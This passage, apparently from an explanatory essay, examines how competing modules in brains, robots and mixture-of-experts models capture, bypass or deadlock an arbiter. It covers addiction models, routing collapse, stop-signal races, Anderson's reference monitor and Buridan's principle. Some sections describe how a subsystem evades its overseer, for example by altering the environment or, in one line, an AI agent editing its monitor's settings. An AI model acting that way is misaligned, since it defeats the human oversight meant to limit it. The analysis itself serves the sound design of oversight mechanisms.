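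The scans again showed activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex that tracked the reliability of both modules. It most closely followed whichever was more reliable at the time, and was weaker when there were four options. One would expect this of an arbiter, but the scans can't show whether the region sets the balance between the modules or only reflects it. In rats, damage to the infralimbic cortex makes heavily trained animals once again respond to the loss of value. Daw and colleagues mention this area as a possible site for the arbiter, but describe the evidence as limited.

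The brain may also compare more than reliability. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* proposes that people weigh the costs and benefits of each module in the task at hand, and reports two experiments in which participants planned more when planning was more accurate than habit. Held et al. (2025) gave some participants a task in which the starting situation often repeated, so repeating a rewarded choice worked well. For others, the situation usually alternated, so planning was more useful. In a later test phase, people who had experienced more alternation planned more. This suggests that people learn how far to trust each module and can carry that trust into a new setting where it may not be appropriate.

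A more basic objection is that the two modules may not be separate. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) reports that a learning signal in the ventral striatum, which researchers had attributed to the habit module alone, reflected both modules' predictions, in the same proportions as people's choices did. If the brain mixes the two during learning, a model in which an arbiter chooses between finished estimates is too simple.

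The reliability model also suggests that a module can gain control without improving. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* applies the model to obsessive-compulsive disorder, which it links to uncertainty in the planning module. The arbiter then trusts the planning module less, so habit can take over even if its predictions are no better than before.

### Addiction as corrupted learning

A drug might corrupt how a module learns its values. In the standard account, the brain learns the value of an action from the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected, and dopamine carries this error signal. As the expectation becomes accurate, the error falls to zero and the value stops changing. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), proposes that addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, by an amount that learning can't cancel, so the error never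 falls to zero and the value keeps rising.

Suppose food is worth 10 to an animal. A drug is worth 2, but it also adds 1 to the error signal, and the error after taking it never falls below 1. Both learned values start at 0 and move by a tenth of the error each time. The learned value of food rises towards 10 and levels off. The learned value of the drug passes 2 on the eleventh use, then rises by 0.1 with every use, and passes 10 on the 91st. An arbiter that picks the larger learned value will choose the drug from then on, although the drug is no more rewarding than at the start.

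Like H59, the drug adds to its own score each time the arbiter selects it. Refusing the drug would have prevented the increase, so this is also capture. The arbiter compares the values correctly, but the drug's value is false.

An experiment on blocking provided evidence against a permanent error signal. If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. In Redish's model a drug always produces some surprise, so the animal should still learn about the sound. In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this prediction with cocaine in rats and found that the familiar signal did block learning about the new one. Learning may therefore be able to offset the dopamine increase, at least in some conditions.

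Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, accept that dopamine is central to addiction and that people have little direct control over it. But they argue that people may still be able to control how it affects their actions, just as they can decide how to act on what they see even though they can do little to change it. A drug could therefore inflate one bid enormously and the person could still be able to resist it. On this view the capture is partial, and treatment could work on the arbiter even if the bid stayed inflated.

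*Rethinking computational models of addiction* objects more broadly that the dominant models fit people's experience of addiction poorly and leave out its psychological and social sides. A model with one corrupted value does not account for poverty or loneliness, although both could change how a drug compares with its alternatives. Redish's account also became broader. Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008), in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, describe addiction as a decision system performing wrongly, which allows for more than one fault. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, still calls the definition of addiction elusive. The 2004 model is therefore better evidence of how a learned value could capture an arbiter than of what happens in every addicted person.

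### More weight for better predictions

In the examples so far, the arbiter used past results to decide whose estimate or action to use. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that good predictions can also give a party more say over the agent's goals. The paper studies a machine that acts for two parties with different goals and beliefs. The machine's policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. If the parties share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their goals. If their beliefs differ, the weights generally have to change as the machine makes observations.

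In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Splitting it gives each 20. If they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this agreement, because it divides the cake the same way whatever its colour. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below a third, splits it if her weight is between a third and two thirds, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds. A robot can carry out the agreement if it starts with equal weights and then multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the observed colour. A red cake raises Alice's share of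 the total weight to 0.9, so she gets the whole cake.

The general rule multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability it gave to everything the machine has observed, given the machine's actions. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one gives each observation a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. The ratio between their weights then doubles with every observation:

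| Observations | Ratio of weights | Share of the better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

After five observations, the machine will favour the worse predictor only if that party would gain more than 32 times what the other would lose. Five opposite observations would make the weights equal again. But a party that assigned zero probability to something that then happened would permanently lose all its weight.

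The arithmetic of Critch and Russell's rule resembles Bayesian updating, in which a forecaster gives more weight to the theory that predicts better. But under their rule, when a party predicts better, its goals gain weight along with its beliefs.

### When influence is deserved

Alice has a good claim to the red cake because she and Bob both preferred the agreement in advance and neither could have made the cake red. Critch and Russell also assume that each party fully knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. Otherwise, one party might be profiting from evidence it had kept from the other. They add that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract after its bets are settled, when the loser may want to leave.

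No such agreement exists between an animal's modules. Suppose hunger and thirst start with equal weight, and each day the feeding module gives the weather that actually occurs a probability of 0.8, while the drinking module gives it 0.4. Under Critch and Russell's rule, thirst would have only 3 per cent of the weight after five days, although the animal would need as much water as before. The animal would do better to use the feeding module's forecasts for all its decisions and leave the weights on hunger and thirst unchanged. The feeding module's forecasts deserve more trust, but giving its goal more weight as well would be capture.

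Accurate predictions can also mislead an arbiter if a module influences which ones it tests. Critch and Russell's rule gives a party credit for predicting what follows from the machine's actions, not for predicting the actions themselves, but those actions determine what there is to predict. Suppose the feeding module predicts well near the bushes and the drinking module predicts well near the stream. If the animal starts near the bushes, the feeding module gains weight with the arbiter and keeps the animal there, so the drinking module has few chances to do well. The scores are accurate but come from a biased sample. Occasional visits to the stream would correct the bias, though the animal would miss a few meals.

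### Routing collapse

A similar loop can occur inside large language models. Many use a design called mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many small networks, the experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a router scores the experts and activates only a few. DeepSeek-V3, a model released in December 2024, activates eight of its 256 experts in each such layer, plus one that is always active. The model has the capacity of a large network but uses only a fraction of the computation for each token.

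An expert learns only from the tokens it processes. At the start of training, random differences lead the router to choose some experts slightly more often. These experts get more training and improve, so the router chooses them even more. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google reported that, without a correction, their router tended to settle on the same few experts. This failure, called routing collapse, wastes the other experts and leaves the few still in use to handle every kind of text.

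Suppose two experts start with scores of 1.01 and 1.00, and each token raises the score of the expert that processes it by 0.01. A router that always picks the higher score gives every token to the first expert. After 100 tokens the scores are 2.01 and 1.00, although the second expert would have learned just as quickly.

This capture involves no motive, since the experts have no goals of their own, make no bids and can't alter their scores. Each choice looks correct at the time because the favoured expert is better by then. The mistake is visible only by comparison with a reference arbiter that considers how its choices affect later learning. That arbiter would have trained both experts, and each could have specialised in part of the text.

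The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training. Google's Switch Transformer, published in 2021, calculates the penalty by multiplying each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability the router gives it, adding up the results and multiplying the total by the number of experts. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if the router uses them equally and 4 if it always uses the same one. Too large a penalty sends tokens to experts that handle them badly, so training has to balance even use against accuracy.

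DeepSeek-V3 mostly avoids this trade-off. It adds a separate adjustment to each expert's score, lowering the adjustment when the expert gets too many tokens and raising it when the expert gets too few. The adjustment affects which experts the router selects, but not how much each selected expert contributes to the output. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, also balances its experts with this kind of adjustment.

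Balance can prevent useful specialisation. In January 2025, researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team pointed out that developers often measured balance over only a few texts at a time. If those texts are all computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code across every expert. The Qwen researchers instead measured balance over a much larger and more varied batch. This allowed some experts to specialise in code while others handled different material, and the models performed better.

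Equal shares suit experts that start out interchangeable. They would be a bad rule for an animal, whose escape module should rarely be in control but must take over completely when a hawk appears.

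## How can a module act without the arbiter's consent?

A module that can bypass the arbiter may act even when it loses a decision, unlike one that has captured the arbiter, which still has to win each time. A module can bypass the arbiter by having its own path to the muscles or motors, by moving before a refusal can take effect, or by altering the world or the information on which the arbiter decides.

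### Paths that skip the forebrain

A touch on the abdomen can make a cockroach walk forward even after its brain has been disconnected from its nerve cord, according to *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity*. Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, write that a vertebrate spinal cord cut off from the brain can also produce the rhythm of walking and coordinate several joints. Cats that have lost the whole cerebrum, including the striatum, can walk too. Depending on the location of the cut, they walk spontaneously or only when an electrode stimulates certain parts of the brainstem.

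Animals that have lost only the cortex can do much more. Merel and colleagues quote an early account of one such cat. In the first days after surgery it walked into a corner and kept pushing its head against the wall, but later it turned aside as soon as its whiskers touched something. Rats without a neocortex often feed, groom or fight at the wrong time or place, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. These animals are weaker evidence of a bypass than the cats without a cerebrum, because they still have their basal ganglia.

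The patterns of many movements are stored in the brainstem and spinal cord. According to *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action*, the forebrain adds the ability to call on them when they are useful. But removing an arbiter shows only what a module can do without one, not whether the module could override a refusal in an intact animal.

The anatomy of intact animals leaves open whether a drive such as hunger can trigger movement while the basal ganglia are inhibiting it. Merel and colleagues describe direct paths from areas that regulate such drives to the brainstem areas that trigger movement, alongside other paths that run through the basal ganglia. But Coizet, Al Tannir and colleagues (2023) point out in *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* that the basal ganglia constantly inhibit some of the same brainstem areas. A command that arrives by the direct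 path may therefore have no effect until that inhibition lifts. One could test this by stimulating a drive area while artificially keeping the output of the basal ganglia high. If the animal moved anyway, the direct path would be a true bypass.

A reflex or other movement that bypasses the basal ganglia may still go through a different arbiter. Humphries, Gurney and Prescott (2005), in *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem*, tested a model of the reticular formation, a network in the core of the brainstem, by letting it control a robot that had to survive. Some versions of the model selected actions effectively. If the real reticular formation does the same, an animal without a forebrain still has an arbiter.

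### Hands that act on their own

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who used whatever objects were within reach, and he called this utilisation behaviour. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reviews the cases reported since then. Lhermitte would show a patient an object such as a glass, bring it close to one hand and wait. He assumed that a healthy person would ask what to do with it. The patients, many of whom had frontal lobe damage, used it without asking, and such patients typically say that they wanted to. Two patients began to study the furniture and comment on the pictures in Lhermitte's home after he just described it as a museum.

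Tim Shallice and colleagues objected that handing someone a glass may look like a request to use it, so they left objects on the desk while the patient was busy with another task. In a later study of 60 neurological patients, the results depended heavily on the method. Nobody used objects left out in this way. Of the 30 patients with frontal damage, three used objects the experimenter handed to them, and 12 used objects that suddenly appeared while they were describing everyday activities. But in another study, two thirds of patients with one form of frontotemporal dementia used objects that nobody had offered them.

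Lhermitte thought that the frontal lobes normally restrain parietal areas that respond to objects, and that frontal damage removes this restraint. Shallice's account has two levels of arbitration. Routine actions compete by inhibiting one another, and a supervisory system strengthens or weakens them when that competition isn't enough. Without the supervisory system, seeing scissors may be enough for cutting to win the competition.

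On Shallice's account, the cutting module wins the routine contest, and the supervisor that should have overruled it sends no refusal. The module therefore doesn't bypass anything, and the case can't show whether a refusal would have stopped it. The supervisor's location is also uncertain, because doctors have seen utilisation behaviour after damage to the frontal lobes, the caudate nucleus, the thalamus and the white matter that connects brain areas. Iaccarino and colleagues conclude that no current theory fully explains the behaviour.

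In alien hand syndrome, by contrast, the patient does object. *Alien hand syndrome in AIDS* (Caixeta, Maciel and colleagues, 2007) describes a left-handed woman of 41 who lost control of her left hand. It would not open a door or hold an umbrella when she wanted it to, and it groped for things she didn't need. She talked to the hand and fought it. *The Role of White Matter Disconnection in the Symptoms* notes that some researchers call such a hand "anarchic" rather than alien, because patients generally know that it is their own.

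One form of alien hand syndrome follows damage to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. *Intermittent Alien Hand Syndrome and Callosal Apraxia in Multiple Sclerosis* reports that the left hand often works against the right. After surgeons cut the bundle, some patients repeatedly dress and undress, or stand still although they intend to walk. *Hemispheric disparity theory* interprets this as the right half of the brain escaping control by the left. If so, it is a bypass, because the left half's signals to stop can't reach the left hand.

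The frontal form, in which the hand grasps and uses objects, is harder to classify. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* suggests that one system in the middle of the frontal lobes starts movements from within, another responds to things in view, and damage to the first leaves the second in control of the hand. The same damage might explain utilisation behaviour. Iaccarino and colleagues describe a patient with damage to the first system on both sides of the brain, whose doctors regarded the utilisation behaviour as a "double anarchic hand". Perhaps patients with damage on one side object to what the hand does because the other side can still form a conflicting intention.

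Patients' reports of their intentions are weak evidence of what controlled the movement. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* notes that electrical stimulation of the brain can cause both a movement and a feeling of having willed it. It proposes that seeing an object automatically prepares a movement, which an automatic inhibition normally cancels. If so, the frontal form is a failure of an inhibition the patient was never aware of, and the conscious objection may not have been a command to the hand.

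### Acting before the refusal arrives

A module without a private path can still act without the arbiter's consent if it acts faster than the arbiter can stop it. Psychologists measure the speed of stopping with the stop-signal task. A participant presses a key as quickly as possible to show which way an arrow points. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal appears shortly after the arrow, and the participant has to hold back the response.

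*On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (Logan, Van Zandt and colleagues, 2014) describes the standard explanation, which Logan and Cowan proposed in 1984. The arrow starts a "go" process and the signal starts a "stop" process. The two race, and the participant responds if the go process finishes first.

Suppose stopping takes 220 milliseconds. If the signal comes 150 milliseconds after the arrow, the stop process finishes at 370. It halts a response due at 400 but is too late for one due at 350. Changing the time of the signal changes which responses get through:

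| Stop signal | Stop process finishes | Response due at 350 ms | Response due at 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 320 ms | Stopped | Stopped |
| 150 ms | 370 ms | Goes ahead | Stopped |
| 200 ms | 420 ms | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Both processes vary in speed from trial to trial, so the full model gives a probability. If the signal comes at time d, the probability that the response goes ahead is

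P(d) = ∫ f(t) × [1 − F(t − d)] dt

where f(t) is the probability density of a response being due at time t, and F(t − d) is the probability that the stop process has finished by then.

A successful stop produces no response to time, so researchers have to infer how long stopping took. Suppose a participant's ten ordinary responses take 310, 330, 350, 360, 380, 400, 430, 450, 480 and 520 milliseconds, and the participant fails to stop 40 per cent of the time when the stop signal comes at 150 milliseconds. If stopping takes a constant time, the responses that get through must be the fastest four in ten, so the stop process finishes between 360 and 380 milliseconds. Stopping therefore takes between 210 and 230 milliseconds from the stop signal.

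The model also predicts that responses that get through will be faster than average. In this example, the fastest four average about 338 milliseconds and all ten average 401. *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* found this pattern across 8,464 participants in a study of adolescents. Responses that got through despite the stop signal averaged 456 milliseconds, and ordinary responses averaged 543. But for 6.2 per cent of participants, the responses that got through were slower than ordinary ones.

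Such exceptions matter because the model assumes that the stop signal does not affect the go process. *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (2021) shows that this assumption fails badly when the signal comes soon after the arrow. Bissett, Poldrack and Logan (one of the model's two inventors) reported violations across 13 datasets with more than 820,000 trials in an earlier presentation of this work, *Systematic Violations of Independence in Models of Response Inhibition* (2019). The violations cast doubt on some estimates of stopping time, but not on the fact that a signal can come too late. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* argues that the two processes may also draw on the same limited capacity. A demanding action could then slow the process meant to stop it.

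Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, note that people sometimes respond even when the stop signal appears at the same moment as the arrow. The stop process would have its longest head start on these trials, so it probably never began, rather than losing the race. Under the test for bypass, this is a failure to refuse.

The participant has also agreed to press the key, so the task measures how late an arbiter can withdraw consent it has already given. People seem to have a similar limit when they decide for themselves when to move. In an experiment described in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a computer detected the brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement and told the participant to stop. Participants could cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began. *Force monitoring reveals single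 trial dynamics of motor control* also found a physical limit, since people could still stop after the force on a sensor had started to drop, but not once it had fallen past a certain level.

An arbiter can avoid the initial race by blocking every action until it approves one. The basal ganglia work this way in the 2001 model, where a command has no effect until the circuit releases it. A race then begins only if the arbiter tries to cancel a command it has already released. A robot like Helix, whose motor policy issues 200 commands a second, has no such protection if its safety check runs while commands are being carried out. If the check takes 50 milliseconds, ten commands go out before the check on the first one finishes. Holding each command until its check finishes solves this, but it delays every reaction by 50 milliseconds, including the reaction to a child who steps in front of the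 robot.

### Changing what the arbiter decides on

A module can also gain control by changing the situation. Suppose a robot has a cleaning module and a charging module, and its charger is in the next room. The arbiter lets the module with the higher bid drive the wheels. The cleaning module always bids 0.5. The charging module's bid is the fraction of the battery that is empty, multiplied by the chance of reaching the charger. If the doorway is clear, that chance is 1, so the robot goes to charge when the battery falls below 50 per cent.

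The cleaning module also has a sweeping arm, which the arbiter does not control. While the charging module is driving the robot back from the charger, the arm pushes a bin into the doorway behind the robot. The chance of reaching the charger falls to zero, and so does the charging module's bid, so the robot cleans until its battery is flat.

Every bid was accurate, and the arbiter compared them correctly. No subsystem deceived another, because the doorway really was blocked. Even the reference arbiter would have chosen cleaning, since the robot could no longer reach the charger. Someone checking the records of individual decisions would therefore find nothing wrong. But this was a bypass, because refusing the cleaning module control of the wheels did not stop the arm.

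A smaller change would be harder to notice. If the bin blocked only part of the doorway and the chance of getting through was 0.6, the charging module would win only when the battery was below about 17 per cent. The robot would still charge, but it would start each trip with much less power to spare.

Suppose instead that the arm moves only when the arbiter has put the cleaning module in charge. The push would then not be a bypass, because the arbiter could have prevented it by refusing that module control. But the arbiter approved only cleaning, without taking the doorway into account. To prevent such pushes, it would have to predict the side effects of the actions it approves, or approve them in smaller steps.

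A module could also change the arbiter's information by controlling where the animal looks. In rats and mice, one side of the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, turns the head towards things low in the field of view, which are often food. The other side triggers escape from things overhead, which are often predators. Coizet and colleagues trace paths from both sides through the thalamus to the striatum. If the food side kept the head down, the animal would see less of the sky, and the escape side would be less likely to bid. The wiring makes this possible but doesn't show that it happens. The basal ganglia also inhibit the colliculus, so they may be able to stop the food side from keeping the head down.

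*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write files, a program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran without that restriction. The operating system was then "in effect an extension of that user", and a program could use it to reach data it could not reach directly. Several teams broke into the system in tests. An AI agent that could edit the settings of the program monitoring it would have a similar way around its limits.

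### The reference monitor

Anderson's study addressed the risk that legitimate users of a computer might write programs to attack it. It proposed a reference monitor, which compares each request with a list of what that user may do. The monitor must always be invoked, be tamper-proof and be small enough to verify.

These conditions depend on one another. Anderson counts any program exempt from the check as part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small. The Honeywell system met none of the conditions. Its hardware check was not always on. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the check either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test fully, and the break-ins showed that it was not tamper-proof.

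The size limit matters because testing alone can't show that a system is secure. Anderson notes that when a team of attackers fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown. The panel therefore wanted developers to write down exactly what a secure system must do, prove that this design was secure, and then show that the finished system matched it.

| Arbiter | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
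|---|---|---|---|
| Basal ganglia | No, spinal reflexes can act first | No, drugs and learning change them | No |
| Separate safety circuit in a robot | Yes, if all power to the motors runs through it | Yes, if no module can alter it | Yes, for a simple rule |
| Router in a mixture-of-experts model | No, if some experts are always active | No, training changes it | Small, but with no exact rule to test it against |

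Brains fail the first two conditions, and this benefits the animal. Reflexes would be slower if they had to wait for the arbiter's approval, and an animal could not learn from its mistakes if its arbiter could not change.

In a learned network, the experts can also influence the router's inputs. The output of the experts in one layer becomes part of the input to the next layer's router, so an expert that handles a token early on can affect which experts handle it later. The router may be only a small calculation, but it can't be proved correct because nobody has an exact definition of the right expert for each token. Engineers can instead place a separate check on the network's output. That check could meet all three conditions if a short rule can express what it should block and all output must pass through it.

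Robots have the best chance of meeting the standard, because a designer can run all the power for the wheels and arms through one circuit that enforces, for example, a limit on force. But the circuit can enforce only rules about things it can measure. Anderson's concept depends on the system identifying each user correctly, messages arriving unaltered and the hardware working. Similarly, a robot that rejects any path leading to a collision needs an accurate map, and a module that could alter the map could get a dangerous path approved. Even a perfect limit on force would not have kept the doorway clear, because the arm could have moved the bin with a gentle push.

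## When does an agent with several goals freeze or keep switching?

An agent can get nothing done even if no module has captured or bypassed its arbiter. It may stand still because waiting wins every decision, or because no action wins in time. It may also switch goals so often that it finishes none of them.

### When waiting scores highest

Suppose a hungry and thirsty animal can eat, drink or wait. Eating gives the feeding module a reward of 1, and drinking gives the drinking module a reward of 1. The episode ends when the animal eats or drinks. The discount factor is 0.9, and the arbiter adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

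Eating and drinking each have a total value of 1, because each action benefits only one module. Both modules value waiting at 0.9, because each one's estimate assumes that the animal will take that module's preferred action at the next step. Waiting therefore totals 1.8, so the animal waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it keeps waiting forever and earns a reward of 0.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls this situation an attractor. The cause is an illusion of control, in which each module's value estimate assumes that the arbiter will follow that module from the next step on. The arbiter adds the two modules' estimates together, even though only one of their assumptions can hold.

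In general, waiting scores γ(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, and acting scores the larger of them. If r₁ is the larger, the animal freezes when

γ > r₁ / (r₁ + r₂)

With two modules of equal reward, the animal freezes at any discount factor above 0.5. If the rewards are 3 and 1, this threshold is 0.75. With more modules, the animal freezes at lower discount factors. If ten modules have equal rewards and the animal can satisfy only one of them, the threshold is 0.1.

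Unlike Buridan's ass, which is stuck between equal options, this animal waits because waiting scores 0.8 higher than either eating or drinking. Breaking ties at random would not help, because the only tie is between eating and drinking, for second place. An arbiter that occasionally chose an action at random would eventually eat or drink in this small example. But Laroche and colleagues point out that an attractor can be a region in which the agent keeps moving without ever pursuing a goal. A random step then usually leads to another place where wandering still scores highest.

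The freeze also depends on whether the animal can come back for what it left. If the bush is one step to its left, the stream is one step to its right, and it can visit both, stepping to the bush scores 1 for the food plus 0.81 for a drink two steps later. That total of 1.81 is slightly more than the 1.8 for waiting. Stepping scores higher than waiting at every discount factor γ below 1 in this layout, because 1 + γ² is more than 2γ. But if there is a third goal one step away in another direction, the animal freezes again, because waiting scores 2.7 and stepping to any of the three scores 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62.

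Laroche and colleagues prove that attractors can't occur if every module is "progressive", meaning that no action is worse for the module than losing one turn. For example, when a machine works through a list of jobs, working on one job may delay the others by only one turn. Movement rarely meets this condition. A step towards the bush delays the drinking module by two turns, one for the step and one for the step back.

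For agents that move around, the condition is instead a limit on the discount factor, γ. If the agent can undo every move and no reward is negative, there are no attractors as long as γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible moves. In a maze with four directions, that limit is one third. In practice it is one half, because an agent in a maze can stay put only by walking into a wall, which leaves three directions with goals in them.

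### Pac-Boy

A low discount factor is one remedy. Another is to change what each module assumes about later decisions. Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions. In egocentric planning, a module expects the arbiter to obey it. In agnostic planning, it expects every later action to be random. In empathic planning, it tries to predict what the arbiter will choose. For the first example above, in which the animal can eat or drink but not both, the totals are:

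| Planning method | Waiting | Eating or drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.80 | 1 | Waits forever |
| Agnostic | 0.86 | 1 | Acts |
| Empathic | 0.90 | 1 | Acts |

They tested these methods on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The maze has 76 positions, and about half of them hold a fruit at the start of each game. Each fruit is worth 1 point. Two ghosts move randomly, and Pac-Boy loses 10 points each time it touches one. The game ends when Pac-Boy has eaten all the fruit or after 300 steps. Each possible fruit position and each ghost has its own module, so about 40 modules are active at the start.

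With egocentric planning and a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there except when a ghost came close. It avoided the ghosts perfectly. This was a deadlock, because any fruit module could have reached its fruit if it alone had controlled Pac-Boy. A tester who checked only whether Pac-Boy avoided the ghosts would have missed the deadlock.

Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 made egocentric planning nearly optimal. This value is above the guaranteed limit of one third but below the practical limit of one half. Pac-Boy went to the nearest fruit, which works well in this game. Agnostic planning had no attractors, but it rarely collected all the fruit. Its ghost modules assumed that Pac-Boy might walk into a ghost at any moment, so the last few fruits seemed too dangerous even when the ghosts were far away. Empathic planning was nearly optimal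 with a discount factor of 0.9.

The low discount factor has a drawback that appears only when rewards are noisy. A fruit ten steps away is worth 0.35 at a discount factor of 0.9 but only 0.0001 at 0.4. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the egocentric modules could no longer detect distant fruit. Empathic planning did better even with noise of 100 times the variance.

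Empathic planning is still an incomplete solution. It is guaranteed to reach the best policy for the agent as a whole if every module receives full information about the situation, but designers usually divide a task so that each module can ignore most of that information. A fruit module in Pac-Boy receives only Pac-Boy's position and whether its own fruit is still there, so it cannot reliably predict where the other modules will send Pac-Boy next. Learning was not guaranteed to settle, although it did in every experiment.

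### Buridan's principle

An attractor is a fault in how modules value the future, and a designer can remove it. But *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) describes a kind of indecision that no design can remove completely.

A donkey stands on a line between two bales of hay, at positions 0 and 1. A(x, t) is its position at time t if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0, t) = 0 and A(1, t) = 1. Suppose that a tiny change in the starting point makes only a tiny change in the donkey's position at time t. Then as the starting point moves from 0 to 1, the position at time t must pass through every value in between. So from some starting points, the donkey is still between the bales at time t. This is true for any t, including one long enough for the donkey to starve.

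The argument about the donkey applies to any device that must turn a continuous input into one of two distinct choices by a deadline. In Lamport's example, a driver stops at a railway crossing and has to decide whether to cross before the train arrives. A driver who arrives early crosses safely, and one who arrives late waits. If the outcome changes continuously with the driver's arrival time, some arrival times leave the car on the track when the train comes. A driver who arrives at one of those times might start to cross, hesitate and switch between the brake and the accelerator.

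Lamport argues that the usual suggestion, a default such as always waiting when in doubt, doesn't solve the problem, because the driver must still decide whether there is doubt, which is another choice based on a continuous input. Noise, another suggestion, doesn't fully solve it either. Small vibrations make it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge, but they can also, very occasionally, nudge a falling ball back towards the edge. Noise therefore prevents anyone from starving the donkey deliberately, but the donkey could still starve by chance.

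Compromise does not always help. A person who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla can have half of each, which is command fusion. A driver who may hit a tree can avoid it by stopping, which gives unlimited time to choose a side. An aircraft heading for a balloon can't stop, but it can climb or dive as well as turn, so it has a continuous range of options. Lamport proves that some starting positions still lead to a collision if the aircraft must get past the balloon and its course depends continuously on where it started.

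### Evidence from computer circuits

Computer engineers met this problem in hardware. A computer has to decide at each step whether a signal from another device has arrived. If the signal changes at exactly the wrong moment, the circuit receives a voltage between 0 and 1. *Anomalous Behavior of Synchronizer and Arbiter Circuits* (Chaney and Molnar, 1973) shows photographs of some circuits hovering at an intermediate voltage for an unpredictable time and others swinging back and forth between 0 and 1 before settling. Computers from several manufacturers had been failing this way because their engineers had assumed that the circuit would always settle within some fixed time, when no fixed time is certain to be enough.

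A computer can usually register a signal one step late without harm, but a half-made decision can cause damage because one part of the machine may read it as yes and another as no. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, describes a spacecraft wrecked in tests before launch. Two circuits read the same signal and settled on opposite values, which turned on too many units at once and burned out the power supply.

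The remedy is to wait a little longer. If a circuit is undecided at time zero, the probability that it is still undecided after time t is

P(t) = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the circuit. Ginosar gives an example in which τ is 10 picoseconds and the circuit has a nanosecond to settle. It would fail about once in 4 × 10²⁹ years. At a low voltage and high temperature, τ might be 100 picoseconds, and a similar circuit would fail every minute or two. Giving that circuit three nanoseconds instead of one would extend the time between failures to more than a thousand years.

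By the same arithmetic, if τ is 50 milliseconds, a contest between modules that starts out balanced has about a one in 55 chance of being unresolved after 200 milliseconds, and about a two in a billion chance after one second. The problem therefore probably matters more for a robot that must swerve left or right within 200 milliseconds, especially if it faces such choices often, than for an animal choosing between food and water, which has plenty of time.

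It is uncertain how much of this applies outside electronics. Lamport considers it an open question whether the principle has ever caused an accident at a railway crossing, partly because investigators would not think to look for it. The assumption of continuity can also be challenged. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* points out that one has to prove that a device behaves continuously, and that some reasonable mathematical models, which mix continuous and discrete quantities, allow a perfectly reliable arbiter. However, the photographs show that real circuits behave much as the continuous models predict.

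Designers can shorten the undecided state by making it unstable. *From Vision to Decision* (2026) analyses a robot controller that does this when two targets are equally attractive. Even the smallest difference between the targets grows until the robot commits to one, and the controller can in effect "flip a coin". Each halving of the initial difference adds only about 0.7τ to the decision time, so long delays are rare. This would not free the animal in the first example, because its waiting state is an attractor, and the animal returns to it after a small push away.

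### Switching after every mouthful

An arbiter that always decides quickly can still make an agent keep switching between goals. Suppose an animal's hunger is 10 and its thirst is 9.5. Its arbiter always picks the greater need, and each bite or sip lowers the matching need by 1. The animal takes one bite from a bush, which lowers its hunger to 9, so it goes to a stream. One sip lowers its thirst to 8.5, so it goes back to the bush. It switches after every mouthful until both needs are met.

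If the module in control now gets a persistence bonus of 3, the animal keeps eating while hunger plus 3 exceeds thirst. After three bites the feeding module bids 7 + 3 = 10, which still beats the drinking module's 9.5. After the fourth it bids 9 and loses control. The drinking module then keeps control for seven sips, until its bid falls to 2.5 + 3 = 5.5, below the feeding module's 6.

| | No bonus | Bonus of 3 |
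|---|---|---|
| Order | 1 bite, 1 sip, 1 bite, 1 sip … | 4 bites, 7 sips, 6 bites, 3 sips |
| Changes of activity | 19 | 3 |
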